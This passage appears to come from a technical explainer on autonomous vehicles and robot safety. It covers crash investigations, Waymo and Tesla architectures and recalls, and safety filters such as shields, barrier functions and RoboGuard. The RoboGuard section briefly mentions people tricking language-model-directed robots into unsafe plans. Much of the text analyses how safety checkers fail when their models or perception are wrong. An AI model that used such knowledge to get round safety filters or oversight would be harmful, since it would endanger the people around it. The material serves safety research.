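Koopman and Exponent disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided the pedestrian. Exponent concludes that a collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. But Exponent also calculates that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the collision, and the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, so the two findings are hard to reconcile. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision between them, but it checked these paths only for conflicts with the taxi's own route.

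### What the logs showed, and when

Investigators could draw these distinctions because the modules left separate records. In Tempe, the logs show the class, the predicted path and the planned action at each moment, so the NTSB could match each wrong prediction to the rule that produced it. The logs also helped investigators check the operator's account. She said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but it had recorded no input from her in the previous 19 minutes. In San Francisco, Exponent went through the perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame, identified the false side impact as the root cause of the pull-over, and ruled out the unsteady classification.

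If one large learned network had controlled either car, its records might have contained the same images and braking commands but no entry such as "bicycle, moving along the next lane". Investigators would then have had to run experiments to find out what the network had responded to.

Logs are of limited use to outsiders while a company controls them. Uber gave the NTSB a detailed dataset and a playback of the sensor data, but Cruise's regulators had more difficulty. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met state and federal regulators the next day, but nobody from Cruise pointed it out at those meetings. Cruise's representatives relied on a video, which some officials may not have seen properly because of a poor internet connection. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that leaders or employees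 had meant to mislead regulators. Cruise accepted that it had failed to inform its regulators properly, but by then California had suspended its permits. Fortune (2024) reports that even the internal investigation could not establish exactly what the remote assistants had seen.

Once engineers knew what was wrong, they could fix it across a whole fleet. Five weeks after the San Francisco crash, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to the NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, the company described a defect that could make a car pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path.

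In both cases the explanation came only after someone had been hurt. Accidents still prompt such investigations. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old crossing midblock in a school zone in Santa Monica, and the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary information about the crash.

Uber might have found the faults in its software before the crash. Its engineers could read the rules at any time, and they regularly reviewed recordings from the cars' cameras. The cars had often met jaywalkers, so earlier logs probably contained other pedestrians whom the software had kept reclassifying and whose tracking history it had dropped. Searching for such cases could have exposed the problem while an operator or enough road could still prevent a collision.

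## Waymo and Tesla: how much structure to keep in learned driving

In Uber's and Cruise's cars, hand-written rules determined much of what happened after the software detected an object. In newer systems, learned networks do most of that work. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Tesla sells cars whose Full Self-Driving (FSD) software drives while the owner watches, and has started its own taxi service. Both companies let learned networks choose the car's path. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the common view of Tesla's system as learned and Waymo's as hand-written rules greatly exaggerates the difference. The companies disagree about how much of the system should stay in a form that people can read and other software can check.

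### End-to-end training with separate modules

Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI, points out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, which designers can use even on a system with separate modules. People often use the term instead to mean a single network that turns camera images into steering commands.

A self-driving car might have one module that detects objects and another that plans the route. If engineers train the detector alone, they might score it by how precisely it locates each object. A 20-centimetre error then counts the same for a parked van across the street as for a cyclist beside the car. In end-to-end training, the software measures the error in the final driving decision and works backwards through the planner into the detector, adjusting the weights of both. The detector learns to be most precise about the cyclist, because mistakes there make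 the driving decision worse than mistakes about the van do.

This works only if a small change in the detector's output makes a small, calculable change in the decision. A label such as "bicycle" won't work because it either stays the same or jumps to another label. Designers therefore connect the modules with embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network develops during training.

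### What stays explicit in Waymo's cars

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes a driving model with three learned parts. The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data and reacts quickly. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, handles unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead, this model can prompt the car to take another route even if the lanes are physically clear. The world decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's path.

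Waymo's driving system once had many more parts, including separate models for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and noticing when a light turned green. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, calls that approach unmaintainable at scale. It argues for fewer, larger models, so that data rather than "brittle human priors" determines what is relevant. This is close to Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson*.

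The encoder passes on embeddings and explicit records of objects and their attributes, and the model also represents road elements explicitly. In early systems, a programmer might have decided that a vehicle's record should hold its type, speed and whether its turn signal was on. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. An embedding can carry information that such a list leaves out, perhaps including the position of a pedestrian's head and arms.

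The explicit records are still useful for checking. Engineers who know what was in a scene can test whether the encoder found all of it, and software can compare a planned path with the objects around the car. But the records no longer limit what the planner can respond to, the way the object classes did in Uber's car. This removes one way for the planner to inherit errors, but makes the system somewhat harder to audit. The Tempe investigators could match each predicted path to an object class. If a Waymo car braked when its records listed a pedestrian standing still, the cause might be that record or something in an embedding that nobody can read.

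### A checker that is partly learned

Waymo argues that a single network from camera to steering wheel makes failures too hard to understand. Its cars therefore have a separate validation layer. Waymo says this layer checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path would break a limit or risk a collision.

This sounds like a list of rules, but Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Some of its checks could be exact, such as calculating from a car's speed whether a path would require harder braking than the tyres allow. Traffic laws are harder to check exactly, because the software first has to recognise that a law applies. A rule against entering closed lanes can be completely strict, but its guarantee depends on the software recognising that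 a row of cones has closed the lane, and that recognition is presumably learned.

The layer also adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the driving model. Suppose each misses one lane closure in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same closure about once in a million. If the layer relies on the driving model's record of the scene, both could miss it almost once in 1,000. Waymo describes the layer as independent, but also says in its December account that the world decoder, which generates the paths, produces signals for validating them. The company has not explained how far the layer depends on those signals.

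### A map that the sensors can overrule

Cruise's taxi moved with a person underneath it partly because its map mislabelled the edge of a lane. Waymo also uses detailed maps, but Waymo says it treats them as "another input" alongside the sensors. A simple calculation illustrates why this helps. Suppose a map marks a lane as open, and such entries are right 99% of the time. The odds that the lane is open are then 99 to 1. The cameras now see cones across it, a sight 1,000 times as likely if the lane is closed. The odds become 99 to 1,000, and the probability that the lane is open falls to

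99 / (99 + 1,000) = 9%

If the designers had programmed the software to treat the map as certain, the probability would have stayed at 100% whatever the cameras detected. The map is still useful in thick fog, when the cameras detect little. Waymo's system learns how to weigh the map against the sensors, so nobody sets odds like these by hand, but the system isn't guaranteed to weigh them correctly.

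Waymo also uses maps as a hard constraint on where its cars may go. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo began changing its maps and weather controls that same day to keep cars away from roads with a high risk of flooding. The engineers did not need to retrain anything first, which is an advantage of having a part that people can edit. At the time of the report, Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy.

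### Tesla, Wayve and Nvidia

Tesla has given up more of its explicit structure. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, says that the company used to favour separate modules because they were much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". For example, a programmer can't write a rule with a fixed waiting time for a hesitant pedestrian that suits every street, but a network can learn from how people behave in many such encounters.

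*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes how Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code in 2024 with one network that turns camera images into driving controls. According to the paper, such networks usually learn first by imitating human drivers and then by reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous situations. The paper also notes that advanced driving models can produce readable outputs, such as a three-dimensional map of occupied space. A learned system can therefore show people some of what it has detected, even if its designers did not build it from separate modules.

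The British company Wayve also trains a single large model for the whole driving task and argues that this makes it easier to adapt to new cities. However, its published diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and Understanding AI could find no details of what it does. Nvidia keeps more traditional software, running a learned driver beside a rule-based one. An evaluator hands control to the rule-based driver if its confidence in the learned one drops. This can help when the system detects a problem, but it may do nothing when the learned driver makes a mistake with high confidence.

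Waymo says it has tried purely end-to-end systems. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that they could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). Waymo has published no comparison to support this, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its long head start.

### The published safety records

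Both companies publish figures comparing their cars with human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, counted Waymo's crashes itself for *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The Tesla figures below are the company's own, as Nebot and Berrio Perez report them.

| | Waymo, counted by Waymo | Waymo, counted by IIHS | Tesla FSD, counted by Tesla |
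|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | No human driver | No human driver | Owner must watch and intervene |
| Miles | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 5.1 million per major collision |
| Roads | Five US areas; human figures for surface streets only | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin | Non-highway roads worldwide |
| Result | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death | 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to police | About 7 times as far between major collisions as the US average |

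Waymo counts its crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. Over 271.3 million miles, its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Three is a small count, but even the top of its 95% confidence range, about nine, is far below 58. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury. That figure adjusts for the estimated 32% of human drivers' injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without the adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%.

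IIHS found a smaller reduction partly because it also counted less serious crashes. It found 81% fewer injury crashes. Its results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Two independent counts now show that Waymo's cars have crashed much less often than human drivers on the roads studied.

Tesla's figure is harder to interpret because it measures the software and an attentive owner together, and owners choose when to switch the software on. The US average also includes many old cars without modern safety equipment. The advantage shrinks from 7 times to 1.7 times when the comparison is with Teslas that people drive themselves with active safety features. Nebot and Berrio Perez call the figures indicative rather than definitive.

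Supervised driving cannot show how safe Tesla's taxis would be with no one ready to intervene. On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. IIHS notes that only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for its competitors.

### Recalls at Waymo

Waymo has a good overall record, but its cars have repeatedly failed in particular ways. The recalls for these failures cover much or all of its driverless fleet, because the cars share the same software.

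| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed |
| November 2026 (two recalls) | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes; failed to stay stopped for police hand signals |

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the school bus fault came from a feature that Waymo had added to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. When a car stopped for a school bus, the software could classify it as blocking the bus and make it drive on while the stop arm was still out. The feature had not caused this problem until August 2025, when Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software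 classified cars as blocking a bus more often.

Separate modules are supposed to prevent this problem. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, explain that fixed interfaces let engineers approve a new version of one module without retesting the whole system. But they warn that this method reaches its limits as modules come to depend on one another, because the values passed between them can each be permissible and still lead to bad behaviour in combination.

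Waymo's engineers identified the cause within weeks, and every affected car had new software by November 17, 2025. No collisions had occurred. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator began to examine in November 2026 whether the repair had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it. The repair may still have made incidents rarer, because almost a year of driving followed it, compared with about two months between the faulty software's wide release and the repair. But some cars were still passing stopped buses, so the fault the engineers had traced was probably not the only one.

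The construction zone failures followed a similar course. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its cars either failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. On May 18, 2026, for example, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo updated the software in June to correct both faults, but Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that cars entered closed lanes at least eight more times between October 1 and November 6. Waymo updated the software again on November 6, and a few days later three more cars entered a coned-off stretch of freeway.

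California banned Waymo from its freeways starting November 11. The state complained of "recurring incursions" into construction zones, and Waymo replied that the latest incident there had caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The two November recalls followed, covering every driverless car in the fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

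By then Waymo had already described the validation layer as a hard backstop that checks compliance with traffic law. Its public accounts do not establish whether the layer failed to recognise the closed lanes, had no suitable rule or was overridden by another priority, but they do show that the layer did not guarantee that cars would obey an important traffic restriction. Waymo's safety comparison also leaves freeways out of the figures for human drivers, so its low crash rate is weak evidence about the roads where these failures happened.

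### Investigations of Tesla

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas with FSD. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) reports that the agency was reviewing 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Some cars had run red lights, and others had changed lanes into oncoming traffic. A year earlier, NHTSA had opened a similar investigation after four crashes in poor visibility.

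Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in which federal records listed FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system, as switched on. The records do not establish that the software caused the crashes. Redactions limit what the public can learn, so part of the obstacle for outsiders is secrecy rather than the network's design. Cruise's regulators had trouble getting the facts even though its car had separate modules and detailed logs.

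Two newer federal files concern Tesla's taxis. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opens a review of how Tesla certified that a car without manual controls meets federal safety standards, so it concerns the vehicle more than its driving. NHTSA opened *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) in October to decide whether to grant a petition, supported by three videos, alleging that the taxis speed. If speed limits were written into the software as rules, it would also need a correct and current record of when each school zone limit is in force, because these limits often apply only at certain times.

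### Why the fleets are not an experiment

We can't conclude from these records that explicit structure makes cars safer. Waymo's cars have lidar and radar, while Tesla's rely on cameras. Waymo chooses where its cars operate, but Tesla's customers can use FSD in many more places. A Tesla owner can also prevent a crash by taking over, and the companies define and count crashes differently. Any of these differences could produce a gap in crash rates, even if both fleets ran the same planning software.

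Comparing Waymo with human drivers doesn't isolate the effect of its architecture either. Replacing the human driver eliminates drunk driving and phone distraction, and an end-to-end network would do that too. Waymo can also withdraw its cars from flooded roads and give them remote assistance. Its architecture has changed over the years as well, as the company merged many small models into fewer large ones. IIHS's *Rise of the machines* uses data that end in 2024, a year before Waymo described its current design, and limits its conclusions to the driverless vehicles it examined.

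To find out what the structure contributes, researchers would have to change it and keep everything else the same. They could train two versions of one system on the same data and sensors, one with explicit object records and one without, then run each with and without the validation layer. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, a review of published work, complains of a lack of direct comparisons and standard benchmarks. Kapse's checklist for choosing an architecture agreed at least partly with the designers' choices for seven of ten known systems, but that does not show the designers chose the safer option. Waymo compared versions with different sensors and found that its cars could see far better with cameras, lidar and radar together, but it did not test the value of the object records or the validation layer in that comparison.

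Public roads would be a poor place for the experiment. At Waymo's rate of about three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, the versions with and without the checker would each have to drive about 2 billion miles to give researchers an 80% chance of detecting that removing it had doubled the rate. Nobody could justify removing a safety check for the test, either. Simulation avoids both problems, and Waymo already simulates billions of miles. But Waymo says its driver, its simulator and the "critic" that grades the driving all build on the same underlying model, so they may miss the same things. If that model doesn't recognise a certain kind of lane closure, the simulator may never produce one, and the critic may not mark a car down for driving through it.

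As a more practical first step, Waymo could publish how often the validation layer rejects a path on real roads. Independent reviewers could then estimate from a sample of rejected paths how many would have led to a crash or a traffic violation. They would also need a sample of approved paths, including those into closed lanes, to find the errors the layer missed.

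## Safety filters for learned robot controllers

Waymo has not published how often its validation layer rejects a path, but robotics researchers have published proofs and failure rates for similar components, which they call safety filters. A learned controller proposes an action, such as a speed for each joint of a robot arm. The filter passes it on unless that action would break a stated safety condition, in which case the filter substitutes a different one.

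This division of labour lets engineers prove something about a robot without understanding its controller. A proof about the filter covers every action the controller could propose, including ones nobody foresaw. But the proof depends on a model of how the robot moves and where the things around it are. That model and the safety condition are the filter's curated source, and a mistake in either can cause an inherited error.

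### Shields

A shield is a filter for which engineers compute the permitted actions before the robot starts. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues build one from a safety rule, written in formal logic, and a simplified model of how the world responds to each action.

One example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. A learned controller opens and closes the inlet valve with the goal of saving energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. In the model, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre flows out.

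If the controller opened the valve with 94 litres in the tank, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second could fill it to 100, which the rule forbids. Starting from 93 litres, the tank would reach 99 at most. The shield therefore blocks the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

The software finds such limits by treating the problem as a game between the controller and the world. It marks the states that break the rule, then keeps marking states from which the world could force the controller into a marked one until it finds no more. The shield permits an action only if every outcome in the model leads to an unmarked state. The game for the tank had 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

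Engineers can place the shield before the controller, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, where it replaces unsafe choices. Placing the shield after the controller also works when the controller has already finished training. However, a controller that trains with the shield in that position may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them. In that case, the shield has to stay on for as long as the robot is in use.

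Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in simulation on a robot in a grid, a car circling a block, a submarine video game and the water tank. The shielded controllers performed at least as well as the unshielded ones and never broke the rules, whereas the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. These environments are simple, and in the grid tests the model was exact.

If somebody fitted the tank with a stronger pump that delivered 3 litres a second, the shield would still let the controller open the valve at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow. The proof holds only if the world matches the model. In the game, the controller wins permanently once the world behaves in a way the model rules out, so the shield need not block any action from then on. Engineers could use such a state as an alarm, since reaching it proves that the model is wrong.

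Newer tools make shields easier to build. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates the model a shield needs from a simulated environment with a single command, so the user does not have to write or inspect it. This is convenient when the environment is itself a program, but in a warehouse someone still has to find out how the floor, the shelves and the people behave.

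### Control barrier functions

The basic shield needs a finite list of states, but distance and speed vary continuously. Control barrier functions are a common way to filter such systems. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe safety with a function h of the robot's state x. The state is safe if h(x) ≥ 0 and unsafe if h(x) is negative. An action u is acceptable if

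ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that action, and α is an increasing function that equals zero when h is zero. A simple choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive number. The condition lets h fall quickly while it is large, more slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all once it reaches zero. A robot that starts in a safe state and always meets the condition therefore stays in safe states.

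Many actions may meet the condition, so the filter picks the one nearest to the controller's proposal k(x):

choose u to minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

If the proposal already meets the condition, it is the nearest acceptable action and the filter leaves it alone.

Suppose a robot is moving at speed v towards an obstacle at distance d and can brake at up to a. It needs v² / (2a) to stop, so engineers can define h as the distance that would remain after a full stop:

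h = d − v² / (2a)

If the robot brakes at u, then ḣ = −v + vu/a, and the condition becomes

u ≥ a × (1 − γh / v)

The table shows the result for a robot moving at 15 metres per second (m/s), with assumed braking of 7 m/s² and γ equal to 1 per second.

| Distance to obstacle | h | Least braking the filter accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 31.1 m | 15 m | 0 |
| 23.6 m | 7.5 m | 3.5 m/s² |
| 16.1 m | 0 m | 7 m/s² |

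When the obstacle is 23.6 metres away, the filter raises a braking command of 2 m/s² from the controller to 3.5 m/s², but leaves a command of 5 m/s² unchanged.

The engineers have to choose h well. If they used only the distance d, ḣ would be −v however hard the robot braked, so the filter couldn't directly influence ḣ. *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) covers high-order barrier functions, which deal with this kind of delay between an action and its effect on h.

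### A valid proof on a wet floor

Now suppose the robot rounds a corner at 15 m/s and detects an obstacle 16.1 metres ahead. With braking of 7 m/s² it needs

15² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16.1 metres

so h is just above zero and the filter allows the state as safe. It demands full braking, but the floor is wet and the tyres can deliver only 4 m/s². The robot now needs

15² / (2 × 4) = 28.1 metres

The robot reaches the obstacle at √(15² − 2 × 4 × 16.1), or about 9.8 m/s. The proof was valid, but it rested on the false premise that the robot could brake at 7 m/s², which would have stopped it just in time.

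Detecting the obstacle earlier might not prevent the collision. Suppose the obstacle is in view from far away and the controller itself never brakes. The filter starts to act at 31.1 metres, when there is still room to stop on the wet floor. But it brakes gently at first, because its formula assumes much harder braking is available later. By the time it commands more than 4 m/s², the robot is 16.6 metres from the obstacle and travelling at about 12.5 m/s. The robot needs nearly 20 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s.

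Ames and colleagues point out that barrier functions offer some protection against noise and modelling errors. If noise or an error pushes the system into an unsafe state, h becomes negative, and the same condition then requires h to rise until the system is safe again. This works for a robot that has drifted slightly too close to a wall and can back away. On the wet floor, however, the filter requires more braking than the tyres can supply, and the robot cannot undo a collision by returning to a safe state.

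### Margins, estimates and learned barriers

The simplest remedy is to add a margin by assuming braking of 4 m/s² everywhere. The robot could then take the corner at no more than √(2 × 4 × 16.1), or 11.3 m/s, which would make it a quarter slower even on dry floors. The guarantee would still fail on a patch of oil that allowed braking of only 2 m/s², where a robot travelling at 11.3 m/s would hit the obstacle at about 8 m/s.

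Another remedy is to estimate the braking while the robot is moving and update the formula, which is one use of adaptive barrier functions. The robot could then travel faster on dry floors. But it learns little about a floor's grip until it brakes or its wheels slip, so just after it reaches a wet patch, the estimate may still describe the dry floor. To keep a guarantee, engineers would have to know the worst possible grip and assume it until measurements ruled it out, which would bring back much of the slowdown that a margin causes.

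Engineers can also learn the barrier function, or the model of how the robot moves, from data. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) cites work of both kinds, including some that uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Learning is useful when nobody can write an adequate formula, for instance for an arm carrying a bucket of water. But an auditor can't check a learned h with a calculator, and h may be positive in a dangerous state that was missing from the data. The theorem's guarantee would then cover the wrong set of states.

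### Filters on learned robot arms

Much recent work concerns vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. According to *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025), one safety layer for such models requires the robot's state, a model of how the robot's actions change that state, and an explicit formula for the safety constraint. Engineers usually have the first two for a robot arm. The formula is harder to supply because it has to include obstacles the robot may never have encountered.

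AEGIS, a filter that Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *VLSA*, gets this information from other learned models. A vision-language model looks at the scene and names the most critical obstacle. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras supply points on its surface. The software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, keeps the largest cluster and encloses it in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. A second ellipsoid encloses the robot's gripper. The barrier function h is based on the distance between the two ellipsoids, and the filter changes any movement that would reduce h too fast.

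The researchers tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a set of 1,600 simulated episodes in which an obstacle stands near the target or in the robot's path. The controller was π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model. The table gives percentages of episodes.

| Tasks | No collision, unfiltered | No collision, AEGIS | Success, unfiltered | Success, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0 | 68.0 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
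| Goal | 20.0 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 82.8 |
| Object | 18.0 | 71.3 | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| Long | 16.5 | 59.8 | 54.3 | 46.3 |
| Average | 17.1 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 67.5 |

The filter made collisions much rarer and, on average, helped the robot finish its task. Hu and colleagues explain that if the robot knocks over an obstacle, the obstacle can hide the object the robot is supposed to pick up.

They also prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle, yet collisions occurred in 31% of filtered episodes. The proof assumes that the software has identified the right obstacle and that each ellipsoid fully encloses its object. But the vision-language model sometimes chose the wrong obstacle, the detector put the obstacle in the wrong place, or the software discarded too many points and made its ellipsoid too small. The filter also covers only the gripper, so other parts of the arm could hit things. A log of h would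 not reveal most of these failures, because the software calculates h from its own estimate of the scene.

Hu and colleagues also ran AEGIS on a real arm and report that it avoided obstacles that the unfiltered controller hit, but they give no rates. *SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) does give rates for a real arm, although its system checks planned routes instead of using a barrier function. A language model writes the program that controls the arm, and separate software rejects any route that passes within 12 centimetres of an obstacle or less than 5 centimetres above it. The language model then has to plan another route. When an obstacle is near the target, a second check makes the gripper approach from the side away from the obstacle.

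Each system made 40 attempts to put a can or a bottle on a plate without touching two obstacles.

| System on the real arm | No collision | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 17.5% | 25.0% |
| Language model without the checks | 45.0% | 27.5% |
| Language model with the checks | 82.5% | 65.0% |

The checks more than doubled the success rate, so in this test the added safety did not reduce task performance. But seven of the 40 attempts still ended in a collision. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the route check gives only a limited guarantee, because it relies on approximate measurements and tests only whether the route meets the obstacle.

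Without the checks, the language model was told to avoid the obstacle and often mentioned it in its written reasoning, but the arm still hit it. In simulation without the checks, the newer GPT-6 Astra avoided collisions in 34.4% of episodes, compared with 43.8% for GPT-5.5. With the checks, GPT-6 Astra avoided collisions in 91.9% of episodes and GPT-5.5 in 86.9%.

### Safe moves that lead nowhere

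AEGIS lowered the success rate on long tasks by 8 points. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter could push the arm into positions that were rare in the controller's training data, such as unusually high above the table. The controller then behaved erratically and could not return to the task. Xu and colleagues add that a barrier filter can block a movement but cannot find a better one, and that long tasks typically need two interventions instead of one.

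Some newer designs address this by including the safety condition in the planning. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies barrier constraints while the model is generating a movement, and reports 82.8% collision avoidance and 81.6% task success on SafeLIBERO. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) guides the robot back towards its goal after a correction and also reports better results than AEGIS on both measures. Comparisons between papers need care. For example, Xu and colleagues allowed up to 900 steps per episode, whereas Hu and colleagues allowed 300 or 550, and extra time gives a robot more chances to finish.

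*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem called a safe dead end, in which a move passes the safety check but leaves the controller with no chance of finishing the task safely. A different controller might still manage it. Ideally, the software would multiply the controller's probability for each move by the chance that the same controller would finish the task safely after that move. Calculating that chance exactly is impractical on a moving robot, so the paper's method, VICS-G, estimates it for a few candidate moves, and only when an alarm suggests something is wrong.

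In one simulated search for an apple, the unfiltered controller failed, with a safety cost of 23. A filter that considered only the next move had the lowest safety cost, 3, but ended the search before reaching the apple. VICS-G reached it with a safety cost of 11. Across six simulated settings, VICS-G reduced the average safety cost by between 1.9% and 57.5%, and its success rate stayed within 2.5 points of the unfiltered controller's. VICS-G still doesn't catch dead ends that trigger no alarm.

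### Masking a robot's actions

Some learned controllers give each possible action a probability, as a language model does with tokens, and use these probabilities to choose. Engineers can therefore mask disallowed actions as they mask disallowed tokens in text. A mask that enforces only a grammar, as in *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026), guarantees that a command is well-formed but not that it is safe.

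The software has to predict the effects of actions to rule out unsafe ones. Whether "forward" is safe depends on where the robot will end up, whereas a parser can check that a bracket is in the right place from the text alone. *Constrained Decoding for Robot Foundation Models* describes a method called SafeDec, which simulates each candidate action with an approximate model of the robot's motion. It then checks the predicted path against a rule such as "always stay at least half a metre from the stairs", written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time.

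*SafeDec*, by Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, describes two versions of a safety filter. The hard version masks every action whose predicted path breaks the safety rule, while the softer version only makes such actions less likely. The softer version therefore treats the rule as a preference, as a soft limit on knowledge graph paths does.

Kapoor and colleagues tested the method on three pretrained navigation controllers. In a demonstration video for *Constrained Decoding for Robot Foundation Models*, the mask keeps a robot out of a forbidden room, and the robot reaches the apple it was looking for by another route. Even the hard version depends on the motion model, because if the robot slides farther than predicted, an action that passed the check can still take it over the boundary.

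Masking can also apply to whole plans. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) separates rules about how a plan is written from rules about the order of its steps, such as opening a fridge before taking something out, and guarantees that the finished plan follows both kinds of rule. With this method, the small model Llama 3 8B beat much larger models, including GPT-4o, at planning household tasks in simulation. A plan that follows every rule can still fail when the robot carries it out, for example if the fridge door is stuck.

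### RoboGuard

Language models now direct some robots by turning a person's request into a plan. In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue that people can trick such robots into unsafe actions, so the robots need several layers of protection that take the situation into account. Keeping a robot a fixed distance from obstacles is not enough to enforce a rule such as "do not block an emergency exit", because the software must first identify which door is an exit.

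RoboGuard adds this kind of protection in two steps. First, a separate language model that does not receive the user's request applies general safety rules to a description of the robot's surroundings, producing formal conditions for the plan to meet. If the description lists door 4 as an emergency exit, the model might turn a general rule about exits into the condition "never stop in front of door 4". Second, conventional software checks the proposed plan against these conditions. If the plan violates any of them, the software finds a plan that meets them all and departs as little as possible from what the user wanted, much as a barrier filter picks the nearest safe action.

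RoboGuard's developers tested it in simulation and on real robots against deliberate attempts to make the robots misbehave. It reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robots carried out from 92% to below 2.5%, without making the robots worse at carrying out safe plans.

The second step can guarantee only the conditions it receives. If the description of the surroundings leaves out the exit, or the language model misinterprets the rule, the software will enforce an incomplete set of conditions. An auditor can at least read the general rules, the description and the resulting conditions separately and find out which was wrong.

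### Hand-written and machine-generated robot rules

Somebody still has to write the general rules. Google DeepMind's Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) compared human-written rules with rules generated by language models in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They call a set of such rules a constitution.

The rule-writing process started with ordinary photographs of homes and offices. One model proposed a hazard to add, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator drew it in. A model then generated good and bad instructions for a robot in that scene and wrote rules against the bad ones. The software merged the rules into a list, leaving out repetitions and conflicts. It could also amend a rule by generating a case in which the rule gave the wrong answer, rewriting the rule to cover that case, and repeating these steps.

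The researchers then gave the model Gemini 1.5 Pro a scene and an instruction and asked whether the instruction violated the constitution. They scored its answers against people's judgements of which instructions were undesirable. In a second test, they told the model to reverse its ordinary sense of good and bad but to keep following the constitution. This shows how much of the performance comes from the rules rather than the model's own judgement.

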